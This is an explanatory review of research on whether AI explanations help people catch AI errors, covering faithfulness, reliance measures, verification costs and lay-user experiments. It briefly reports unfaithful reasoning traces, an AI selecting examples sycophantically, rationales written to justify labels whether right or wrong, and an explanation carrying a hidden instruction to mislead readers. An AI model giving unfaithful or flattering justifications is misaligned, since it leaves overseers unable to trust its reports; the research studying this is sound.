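# Who can judge an AI model's reasoning, and do explanations help people catch its errors?

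## Explanations, expertise and how error detection is measured

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. A program that reads skin photographs may colour the part of the image that most affected its diagnosis, and a chatbot may print several paragraphs of working before it gives a number. In explainable AI, the field that designs and tests such material, an explanation is anything that comes with an AI's answer and purports to tell a person why the AI gave it. One hope is that explanations will help people supervise AI, because someone who sees the reasons for a conclusion should notice when it is wrong. Whether people do notice depends on the explanation and on what they already know, and researchers have to count the errors people catch to find out.

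In an experiment by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, lay participants first completed a tutorial on the usual warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer: asymmetry, ragged border, mixed colour, large diameter and change over time. In one case, an image classifier labelled a mole as melanoma when it was a dysplastic nevus, which looks irregular but is benign. One of the reasons shown with the label was "The shape of one half does not match the other half." A lay reader who has just taken the tutorial may see that the halves do differ and accept the label. A doctor can agree with the same sentence and still reject the diagnosis, because many harmless moles are lopsided.

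The doctor in this pair is an illustration, since the physicians in the experiment had a different and harder task. But the contrast follows an account that the study's lead author gave to MIT News, reported by Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The lead author thinks a clinician arrives with a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an initial opinion.

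### What people see

The heat map is probably the most familiar kind of explanation. It is a form of feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. For the mole, it might highlight one edge of the lesion. A second kind shows similar examples. For each new photograph, Xu and colleagues retrieved the three training images closest to it in the classifier's numerical representation, so that the user could compare them by eye. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant might learn that it would have approved the same application with an income 5,000 dollars higher.

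The other kinds of explanation are prose. A written rationale gives reasons for the answer, as the list next to the mole does. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before giving its answer. Traces can be very long, so some products show a summary instead.

One mathematics problem shows how much explanations of the same answer can differ. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, including the integral of x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. The language model DeepSeek R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. Its trace proposes a symmetry shortcut, derives the shortcut again as a check, and then integrates by parts line by line. Another model's summary keeps the shortcut but replaces the integration with a remark that the necessary calculations yield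 the result, which leaves out the arithmetic a reader would need to check. A third model wrote a one-sided rationale for why the answer is correct, and a two-sided version that adds ways the answer could have gone wrong, such as a sign error that would turn π²/4 − 2 into π²/4 + 2.

The rationales for the integral and the mole are both post-hoc explanations, meaning that a model wrote them after the answer existed. In both cases, a different model had given the answer.

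### What an evaluator may know

At least four kinds of knowledge matter for judging an AI's reasoning, and a person can have any of them without the rest. The common division of people into experts and novices treats expertise as a single quantity.

Subject expertise is knowledge of the field that a question belongs to, such as dermatology or number theory. Knowledge of the particular task is narrower. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates who shared a basic grounding in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Before each problem, they asked participants whether they knew the answer at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it. The responses varied from problem to problem. The lay participants in the mole experiment, by contrast, had gained a little knowledge of the task from their tutorial and practice questions but had no background in dermatology. That is enough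 to confirm that a mole is asymmetric, but not to know how much the asymmetry should count.

Method expertise is knowledge of how AI models, and the tools for inspecting them, work and fail. Someone with this expertise would want to know whether the classifier produced the text next to the mole, but she might not be able to tell a melanoma from a nevus.

The fourth kind is this model's track record, meaning how often it has been right and on which cases. People can learn it through outcome feedback, where someone tells them the right answer after each case. Xu and colleagues selected images so that the classifier was right on 10 of every 12. A person who knew only this could score 83.3% by accepting every label without looking at the moles, but would not know which two labels in each 12 were wrong. A more detailed record helps more. The same experiment found that the AI performed poorly on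 atypical symptoms and unexpected features in an image, and a user who knew that would know which labels to be suspicious of.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from people with little of this knowledge. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice in the right cases, and 20 of them recruited lay users or crowd workers. Nearly half set tasks unrelated to any expertise the participants had. Results from such samples are more informative about the general public than about people who supervise AI systems for a living.

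### The answer, the stated reasoning and the computation

Asking whether an AI's reasoning is sound can mean asking about its answer, its stated reasoning or its computation, and any one of these can be sound when another is not. For a classifier that checks moles for melanoma, the answer is sound if the label is correct. The stated reasoning is sound if the listed reasons are true and support the label. The computation is whatever the classifier's arithmetic responded to when it produced the label.

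A model can give a correct answer with bad reasons. In *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025), a dermatologist assessed SkinGPT-4, a model that describes and diagnoses skin images, and found cases where it named the condition correctly but its description did not fit the picture. In one case, it described a large pink bruise on a knee from a fall or injury, which did not match the patient's presentation.

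The mole example shows the reverse. Xu and colleagues report that their written rationales rarely contained invented clinical signs and more often relied on ambiguous criteria that the image only partly met. Every observation in such a rationale can be more or less true and the diagnosis still wrong, because in medicine good evidence often supports a wrong diagnosis.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, roughly measure how often an AI model's answers are right when its citations support them and when they don't. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and attaches citations to its answers, and asked physicians whether the cited sources supported each answer. For 192 questions, they had ratings from three physicians. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority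 found at least one supporting citation, and 65.8% of the time when the majority found none. Support was clearly informative, but about one supported answer in fourteen was wrong, and most unsupported answers were right.

The computation is harder to examine. Suppose the classifier had learned that photographs with a ruler in the frame tend to show melanomas, because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. It could then label a melanoma correctly because of the ruler, while a language model wrote an accurate paragraph about the ragged border, which had played no part in the result. The mole experiment allowed for this mismatch. Xu and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4V each image and the classifier's label, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain the reason for the diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's internals. If the label for the same mole had been "nevus",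 GPT-4V would have been instructed to justify that instead.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. A reasoning trace at least comes from the model that gives the answer, but it can still be unfaithful, and Palod and colleagues cite several studies in which traces were. The remark about the bruise on the knee could have accompanied a sensible computation or a hopeless one, and nobody can tell which from the text.

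Judging a model's answer, its stated reasoning and its computation also takes different kinds of knowledge. To judge the answer, a person must be able to do the task or look up the outcome. Judging the stated reasoning takes subject expertise, and judging the computation takes method expertise and some access to the model's internals. A dermatologist's approval of a model's rationale is therefore a judgment of the dermatology in the text and doesn't establish how the model computed its answer.

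### Measures of reliance

In the simplest experiment, a person sees an AI's answer and either accepts or rejects it, and the experimenter knows whether the answer was right. The main measures come from counting the four possible outcomes.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Error detection rate | wrong answers rejected ÷ all wrong answers |
| Overreliance | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers |
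| Underreliance | right answers rejected ÷ all right answers |
| Accuracy of judgment | (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) ÷ all answers |
| Human-AI synergy | accuracy of person and AI together − the higher of their separate accuracies |

Overreliance is 100% minus the error detection rate. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. If reliance were perfectly appropriate, error detection would be 100% and underreliance would be zero. Describing anything less than perfect takes both numbers. Synergy exists when the last quantity in the table is positive.

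In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people accept 90% of its right answers and reject 30% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 97% of the right answers and reject 20% of the wrong ones.

| Of 100 cases | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 77.6 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 2.4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 | 16 |
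| Wrong answers rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Correct judgments | 78 | 81.6 |
| Error detection rate | 30% | 20% |

Average accuracy rises by 3.6 points while people catch a third fewer errors. The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a the rate at which people accept those, and d the error detection rate, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × d.

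When p is 0.8, a change in how people treat right answers counts four times as much as an equal change in how they treat wrong ones. The 7-point gain in a adds 5.6 points to average accuracy, while the 10-point loss in d subtracts only 2. The more accurate the AI, the less its errors count in the average, so error detection can decline a lot without lowering the average. If the AI's accuracy were below about 59%, the same two changes would lower it.

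Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. In the example, explanations prevent 5.6 needless rejections but add 2 accepted errors. If accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.8 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good. A missed cancer, for example, can easily be more than 2.8 times as harmful as an unnecessary second opinion.

Explanations can create synergy and still lower error detection. When each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one, so 81.6 is also the accuracy of the person and the AI together. The AI alone scores 80, so the explanations have created synergy if the person alone scores below 81.6. Synergy is still a demanding standard. In the mole experiment, laypeople's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI help, but the AI alone was right 83.3% of the time, 7.5 points more than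 the pair.

Many experiments ask people for their own answer first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise. This design makes it possible to see what the advice changed. Suppose a doctor takes the benign mole for a melanoma and the AI then says melanoma too. The simple count records overreliance, although the doctor would have made the same mistake unaided. To exclude such overlaps, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases in which one party starts out right and the other is wrong:

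- **Relative AI reliance**: of the cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance**: of the cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Chanda and colleagues calculated both for 46 physicians who used CORA. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were nearly equal, at 64.3% (110 of 171 cases) and 64.6% (31 of 48). But self-reliance differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer. Physicians who saw no support for a wrong answer kept their own right one in 23 of 25 cases. When they did see support, they kept it in 8 of 23. The rise in average accuracy does not reveal this difference. These numbers are small, and the physicians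 rated the citations themselves, so some may have found a source supportive because they already accepted CORA's answer.

Overreliance rates from different studies may not be comparable, because "overreliance" can refer to different fractions. Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right initial decisions that AI advice turned wrong, divided by the number of decisions in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The CORA physicians gave up 17 right answers for wrong advice. That is 35% of the 48 cases in which they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but under 8% of all initial disagreements, of which there were at least 219.

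Palod and colleagues use another fraction, "false trust", which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It can move in the opposite direction to overreliance. With no explanation, participants accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers, and false trust was 47.3%. With the one-sided rationale, they accepted 58.0% of the wrong answers, but false trust fell to 43.9% because they also accepted many more right answers.

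### Why ratings of trust and helpfulness do not measure error detection

Calculating any of the formulas above requires knowing, for each case, whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. A seven-point rating of agreement with "I trust the AI system's outputs" provides neither fact. It measures an attitude, and people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may highly trust a system that merely agrees with them, or depend on one they distrust because they have nothing better. Observing behaviour isn't enough either unless the AI's answers are also checked, because the share of decisions in which people side with the AI rises whether they accept more of its right answers or more of its wrong ones.

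Helpfulness ratings have the same defect, and Palod and colleagues show how misleading they can be. After each problem, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided rationales, 72.4% of the two-sided ones and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But people also accepted the most wrong answers with one-sided rationales (58.0%, against 54.0% with traces and 46.9% with two-sided rationales). The one-sided rationales were also written by a different model from the one that produced the answers, and it had no information about how those answers were reached. With 25 participants per condition and four wrong answers per participant, the difference between one-sided rationales and traces is about four acceptances, which could easily be chance. The difference between one-sided and two-sided rationales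 is about eleven.

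## Why an explanation might or might not reveal an error

People can find an explanation helpful and still accept a wrong answer, and theories differ on why. A person may be unable to check the answer, may not find checking worth the effort, or may find the explanation just as convincing when the answer is wrong.

### Checking an answer more cheaply than solving the problem

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can take the answer on faith, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, she can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path herself. Computer science has many problems like this.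 Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take an exponentially long search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

When checking is this easy, even an inaccurate AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 classes with 80% accuracy and gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she can take its answer in those cases and classify the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

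A cited passage, like a path drawn through a maze, can let a person check an AI's answer without redoing the task. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and marks the sentence in a trustworthy source that gives his birthplace, a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. A list of feature weights usually doesn't allow this, because it describes how the model treated the input, and a model can respond to sensible things and still be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that an AI wrongly labels positive. The highlighted words do praise the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. To discover that, a person has to read the whole review, which means doing the task herself.

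Both explanations highlight text, so whether a person can verify the answer doesn't depend on the format alone. It also depends on the question. If an AI has to name the nearest of three exits from a maze, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest paths to all three would be enough. A check can also reveal an error without settling the answer. If the AI's path crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but another route may exist.

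Feature weights sometimes expose a mistake. If a classifier diagnoses lung cancer and the heat map highlights something outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because AI models often make bad decisions for credible reasons. A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the answer because of that reason makes a mistake.

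Checking an explanation also takes knowledge. Almost everyone knows that a path may not cross a wall, but checking the reasoning trace for the exam integral line by line requires following a symmetry argument and integrating by parts. Fok and Weld compare this with psychological research on groups solving puzzles, where one member with the right answer can convince the rest if they know enough to recognise it. Diagnosing a mole is a harder case, because true observations about the mole don't prove the diagnosis. Nobody can prove a prediction about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, when the decision is made.

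On this account, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. An AI could guess a maze's exit and draw a path to it afterwards, and people could check the path just as easily.

As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 combinations of study and task. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people and AI together achieved synergy. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three, the AI's answer and confidence score produced synergy without any explanation. Two of the studies used written rationales for multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld counted the interactive rationales in one as verifiable but not the rationales in the other. They made these judgments when they could already see the studies' results, so the table is weaker evidence than if someone had classified the explanations before the results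 were known.

### Deciding whether to check

A person who can check an answer may still not bother. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain, and accept the AI's answer when the effort isn't worth it. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this accounts for many of the experiments in which explanations did not help. In one, participants estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation was a list of ingredients. Adding up the ingredients took about as much work as judging the whole plate. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and that higher rewards for accuracy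 will reduce it too. Their own experiments with mazes mostly support these predictions.

A simple rule expresses the idea. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss she avoids by finding it, and c the cost of checking. She should check when

p × d × L > c.

The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Checks? |
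|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| Expert | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Novice, explanation makes checking easier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Expert, explanation makes the AI seem more reliable | 0.05 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 1.5 | No |

The easier check raises the novice's error detection rate from zero to 50%. The reassuring explanation lowers the expert's detection rate from 90% to zero if the AI is still wrong in one case in five. A single explanation could easily both make checking easier and reassure the reader. If checking takes the novice less effort (0.8) but the novice also comes to believe that p, the chance that the AI is wrong, is 0.05, the novice doesn't check, because the expected gain falls to 0.25.

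*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a fuller version of the rule for a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In its model, finding an error is worth less than the full loss the error would cause, because the worker then has to redo the task and may fail. In the main numerical example, success is worth 14 units more than failure and the worker gets a redone task right 75% of the time, so finding an error is worth 10.5 units minus the effort of the extra work. A novice is at a disadvantage both in finding errors and in fixing the ones she finds.

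In the model, the worker's interests can also differ from her employer's. The novice in the table who doesn't check is acting sensibly if her loss from an error is 10. If her hospital's loss from the same error is 50, the hospital would want her to check, because the benefit to it is 5 and the burden of checking is 1.5. Huang and colleagues show that when an institution has more at stake than its workers, a better AI can make the results worse for workers who are poor at checking, because it becomes worthwhile for them to delegate without checking. This can happen without laziness or bias, though overestimating the AI makes it more widespread.

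As an example with real data, Huang and colleagues applied the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone got 44.7% of them entirely right, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. From these results, they estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. That estimate is very fragile, because the clinician with the AI got only one more case right than the AI alone.

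Experts also have reason to skip an explanation that would help them catch few additional errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a paper on chains of AI agents, gives the rule that a more thorough check is worthwhile only if the extra detection justifies the extra effort. Suppose the expert finds 90% of errors by looking at the mole, and reading a rationale as well would raise this to 95%. Reading the rationale is then worth only 0.2 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.1. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which clinicians had no time for feature-based explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence of clinical validation, which was a reasonable request by this rule.

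### How much a convincing explanation proves

People who don't check an answer can still judge whether the explanation sounds right. That impression is evidence about the answer only if explanations tend to sound different when the AI is wrong. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. If the AI is right 80% of the time, and a person finds its rationales convincing at rate a when it is right and at rate b when it is wrong, then after a convincing rationale she should believe the answer with probability

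0.8a ÷ (0.8a + 0.2b).

Here is another illustration with invented rates.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the rationale convincing when the AI is right (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Finds the rationale convincing when the AI is wrong (b) | 85% | 40% |
| Belief in the answer after a convincing rationale | 81% | 90% |
| Belief in the answer after an unconvincing rationale | 73% | 40% |

A convincing rationale should raise the novice's confidence only from 80% to 81%, so if she feels much surer than that, she is overconfident. The expert gains most from unconvincing rationales, because they halve her belief in the answer.

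Suppose reading the rationale is free, and the novice and the expert then each use the earlier rule to decide whether to make a separate check at a cost of 1.5. For the novice, the check is worth about 0.95 after a convincing rationale and 1.36 after an unconvincing one, so she doesn't check in either case and the rationale has no effect on what she does. For the expert, the check is worth 5.4 when the rationale fails to convince her, so she checks then and accepts the answer otherwise. Before, she checked everything and caught 90% of the errors. Now she catches 54%, because 40% of the wrong answers come with rationales that convince her. By the rule's measure, her average net gain per case still rises from 0.30 to 0.78, since she makes only a fifth as many checks. Whether the extra missed errors are acceptable depends on whether L includes everyone's losses or only hers.

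*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a general result about when to follow an easy check with a more demanding one. If the easy check produces a score, an optimal policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those that score below a lower one, and use the more demanding check on the rest.

Real explanations differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019) examined a sales-forecasting model with LIME, a common feature-attribution method. LIME ranked advertising costs among the five most important features in 18.8% of the forecasts with large errors and 18.7% of the reasonable ones, so seeing that feature on the list should not change anyone's opinion of a forecast. The physicians' ratings showed that CORA's citations were far more informative. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) tested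 1,000 images of handwritten digits, half of them misclassified, and found that the size of the explanation separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A person needs no subject expertise to use explanation size, but the classifier's confidence score worked about as well.

In the mole experiment, GPT-4V had to justify the classifier's label whether it was right or wrong, which is a reason to expect its rationales to do little to help readers tell right labels from wrong ones. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses a similar case, in which an AI picks examples that fit a user's hypothesis and the user takes them for independent evidence. Even a perfect Bayesian goes wrong here, because the examples would have fitted the hypothesis whether or not it was true. The paper concerns a user's hypothesis rather than an AI's diagnosis, but a reader who treats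 GPT-4V's rationale as further support for the label makes the same mistake by counting the label twice.

Each statement in an explanation can be true, as in the film review. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) therefore models the choice of what to highlight as a signalling scheme, like those in economic theories of persuasion, and distinguishes naive readers from others.

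### What an explanation can add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a theorem that seems at first to make explanations pointless. They consider explanations that a program computes from the input and the model's answer. An ideal reasoner who has both, and who knows how they relate to the truth, could work out for herself anything useful that the explanation contains. If R is the best expected performance possible with given information, X the input, Y the AI's answer and Z the explanation, then

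R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y).

By the same reasoning, the AI's answer is worthless to her if she sees everything the model saw.

So explanations can help only because people fall short of this ideal, which Guo and colleagues say can happen in several ways. Someone may read the input imperfectly and find a few highlighted features easier to interpret than a whole X-ray. Someone else may have accurate beliefs but act on them poorly, and use the explanation to judge when to follow the AI. But a person who knows nothing about how inputs relate to outcomes or how often the model is right has no basis for judging the answer or the explanation. To help this person, the explanation would have to include the probability that the answer is correct. Apart from what they learned in a tutorial, the lay participants in the mole experiment were in this position.

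Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations must be verifiable to be useful. A summary of a model's accuracy can't be used to verify any particular answer, but it can improve decisions by prompting people to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak. This objection is fair for decisions in general but weaker for catching errors, because a person who knows only that the model is often wrong still has to find out which answers are wrong.

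They also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heat maps highlighting the words important to the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heat maps highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted.

An explanation may also help a person combine the AI's opinion with her own. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models experts whose evidence partly overlaps. Suppose a doctor and an AI both suspect melanoma. Their agreement is weaker evidence of melanoma if both are responding to the same ragged border than if the AI has picked up a change in colour that the doctor missed. The AI's answer alone doesn't show which is the case, but a rationale lets the doctor count only the evidence that is new to her.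 This works only if the rationale lists the evidence that produced the answer, as the paper's definition of a rationale requires. Faithfulness therefore matters more for single decisions than Fok and Weld allow. A doctor reading GPT-4V's paragraph can't tell what the classifier responded to, or how much of it she had already taken into account.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted SHAP, another feature-attribution method, to highlight information that people had not already used in their own decisions. In a crowdsourced experiment, people who saw these highlights along with ordinary SHAP explanations reduced their errors more than people who saw only the ordinary explanations.

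### Purposes other than catching the error at hand

The arguments so far concern one person deciding about one answer. Fok and Weld limit their claim to that situation and accept that explanations may be valuable for other reasons.

One is learning, since a check that isn't worth making for its own sake may be worth making as practice. The novice in the first illustration loses 0.5 each time she checks, because she gains 1.0 and gives up 1.5. If 30 such checks raised her detection rate to the expert's 0.9, she would have a net gain of 0.3 on every later check and make up the earlier losses after 50 cases. But she will hardly improve unless she finds out which answers were wrong, so this benefit probably depends on that feedback as much as on the explanations.

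Explanations can also let people contest decisions about themselves. Fok and Weld point to the "right to explanation" associated with the European Union's data protection law. A loan applicant can't judge whether the bank's model predicts defaults well, but she knows her own income. If she learns that another 5,000 dollars of income would have changed the outcome, and the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she can spot an error that a credit expert would miss. The explanation has to be faithful for this to work. If the model actually turned her down because of her postcode, correcting the income figure won't change the decision.

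The most important exception to the arguments above may be the search for systematic faults. Suppose a skin classifier relies on rulers, so its heat maps highlight a ruler in 30% of photographs, compared with 10% for a sound classifier. A single highlighted ruler is little evidence that the diagnosis is wrong, since the mole may well be a melanoma. But each heat map is also weak evidence about whether the classifier relies on rulers, and this evidence accumulates across photographs. If 9 of 30 heat maps highlight a ruler, the odds that the classifier relies on rulers go up about a hundredfold. A user who sees only one case at a time couldn't make this calculation, which is again only an illustration and assumes that the heat maps are faithful.

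Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested a small version of such an audit. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. They then asked a judge, a third language model standing in for a person, to decide from a sample of text whether the model that produced it had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described the internal features most active in the model. Three features contained nearly all the information available for the decision, but they raised the judge's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features raised it by 4.

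## Experiments with lay people using explained predictions

Much of what researchers believe about explanations and overreliance comes from experiments between about 2018 and 2024 with people who had no special training. Participants made a series of small decisions, such as whether a review was positive, with advice from a classifier or a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had chosen in advance. Some participants also saw an explanation of each prediction. The models were weak by current standards, but the researchers could control when the AI was wrong and count how many people noticed.

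### More agreement, whether the AI is right or wrong

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI's predictions came with explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will probably raise their accuracy, even if they never notice any of its errors.

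Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, which left about 100 in each condition after screening. Each participant judged either 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or answered 20 logic questions from a law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted text. For logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had prepared to support the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

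On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which is better than either people or the AI alone. Highlighting the words behind the AI's answer left accuracy at 88%. No explanation significantly improved on the confidence score in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, and the average combines these two changes.

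Highlights may have this effect because they steer reading. Bansal and colleagues suggest that someone may stop at a highlighted first sentence and miss a negative ending. When they asked participants how they had used the AI, about 9% described using the explanations to read faster, and only 5% to check the AI's reasoning. In a pilot study, highlighting words for both possible answers led people to accept fewer errors, but they also benefited less when the AI was right. In another version, a researcher picked the most convincing phrases by hand. More participants found these useful than the automatic highlights (53% against 38% for beer reviews), but participants weren't significantly more accurate with them.

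Palod and colleagues found the same contrast in 2026, when people accepted more wrong answers with one-sided rationales than with two-sided ones.

### Seeing the whole model

The automatic highlights came from LIME, which only approximates what a classifier responds to, so a more faithful explanation might have worked better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used a linear regression that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model was simple enough to show people its exact calculation, which is as faithful as an explanation can be. In the simplest version, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000. Some participants saw these numbers, and others saw only the predicted price.

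In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the simple model in full were better at predicting its estimates. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have been more accurate if they had. The last apartment, invented for the test, had an unusual layout of one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it counted every bathroom at full value. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

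The numbers on the screen could reveal the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the large bathroom coefficient to work out where the model would fail, and designed the apartment accordingly. They knew the method well enough to ask what a linear model does with an unusual input. The same numbers seem to have distracted participants from the apartment.

### Getting people to look

Two further experiments support the idea that people were distracted. In one, 1,000 participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates with its help. Seeing the model's numbers no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the other, with 800 participants, half saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the numbers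 again made no significant difference. Without the warning, people who saw the numbers were still worse at correcting the model's mistakes. Such a warning requires a person or another program that can identify unusual cases.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether changing when people see an AI's advice would make them think harder about it. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient in 75% of cases. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of its suggested replacements. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so a person could find the error by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the rice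 was missing from the list.

Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to commit to an answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to ask for the advice. These three designs, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick, habitual judgments.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
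| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Participants without an AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals that the AI got wrong, so many of the people who accepted its errors could presumably have done better alone. The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost on these meals. Average accuracy hardly changed while accuracy on the AI's errors rose by 19 points, so accuracy on the other meals must have fallen, by these figures from about 72% to 67%. This trade-off is worthwhile only if accepting the AI's errors does more harm than missing its good advice.

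The experiment can't show that the explanations caused the overreliance, because every group that had an AI also saw explanations. It also found no significant differences among the three designs, so it is only weak evidence for committing first. People who gave the AI higher trust ratings did worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. But both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient.

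Later work makes committing to an answer first look less effective. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 283 people who predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. In one case, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and the case was an easy one in which the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. But participants spent less than five seconds on their final decision in 44.8% of all cases, and took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

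Committing to an answer first may therefore give people a reason to skip the explanation when the AI agrees with them. If both are wrong, the explanation is the only thing on the screen that might reveal the error. When the AI agreed with them, participants changed their answer less than 1% of the time.

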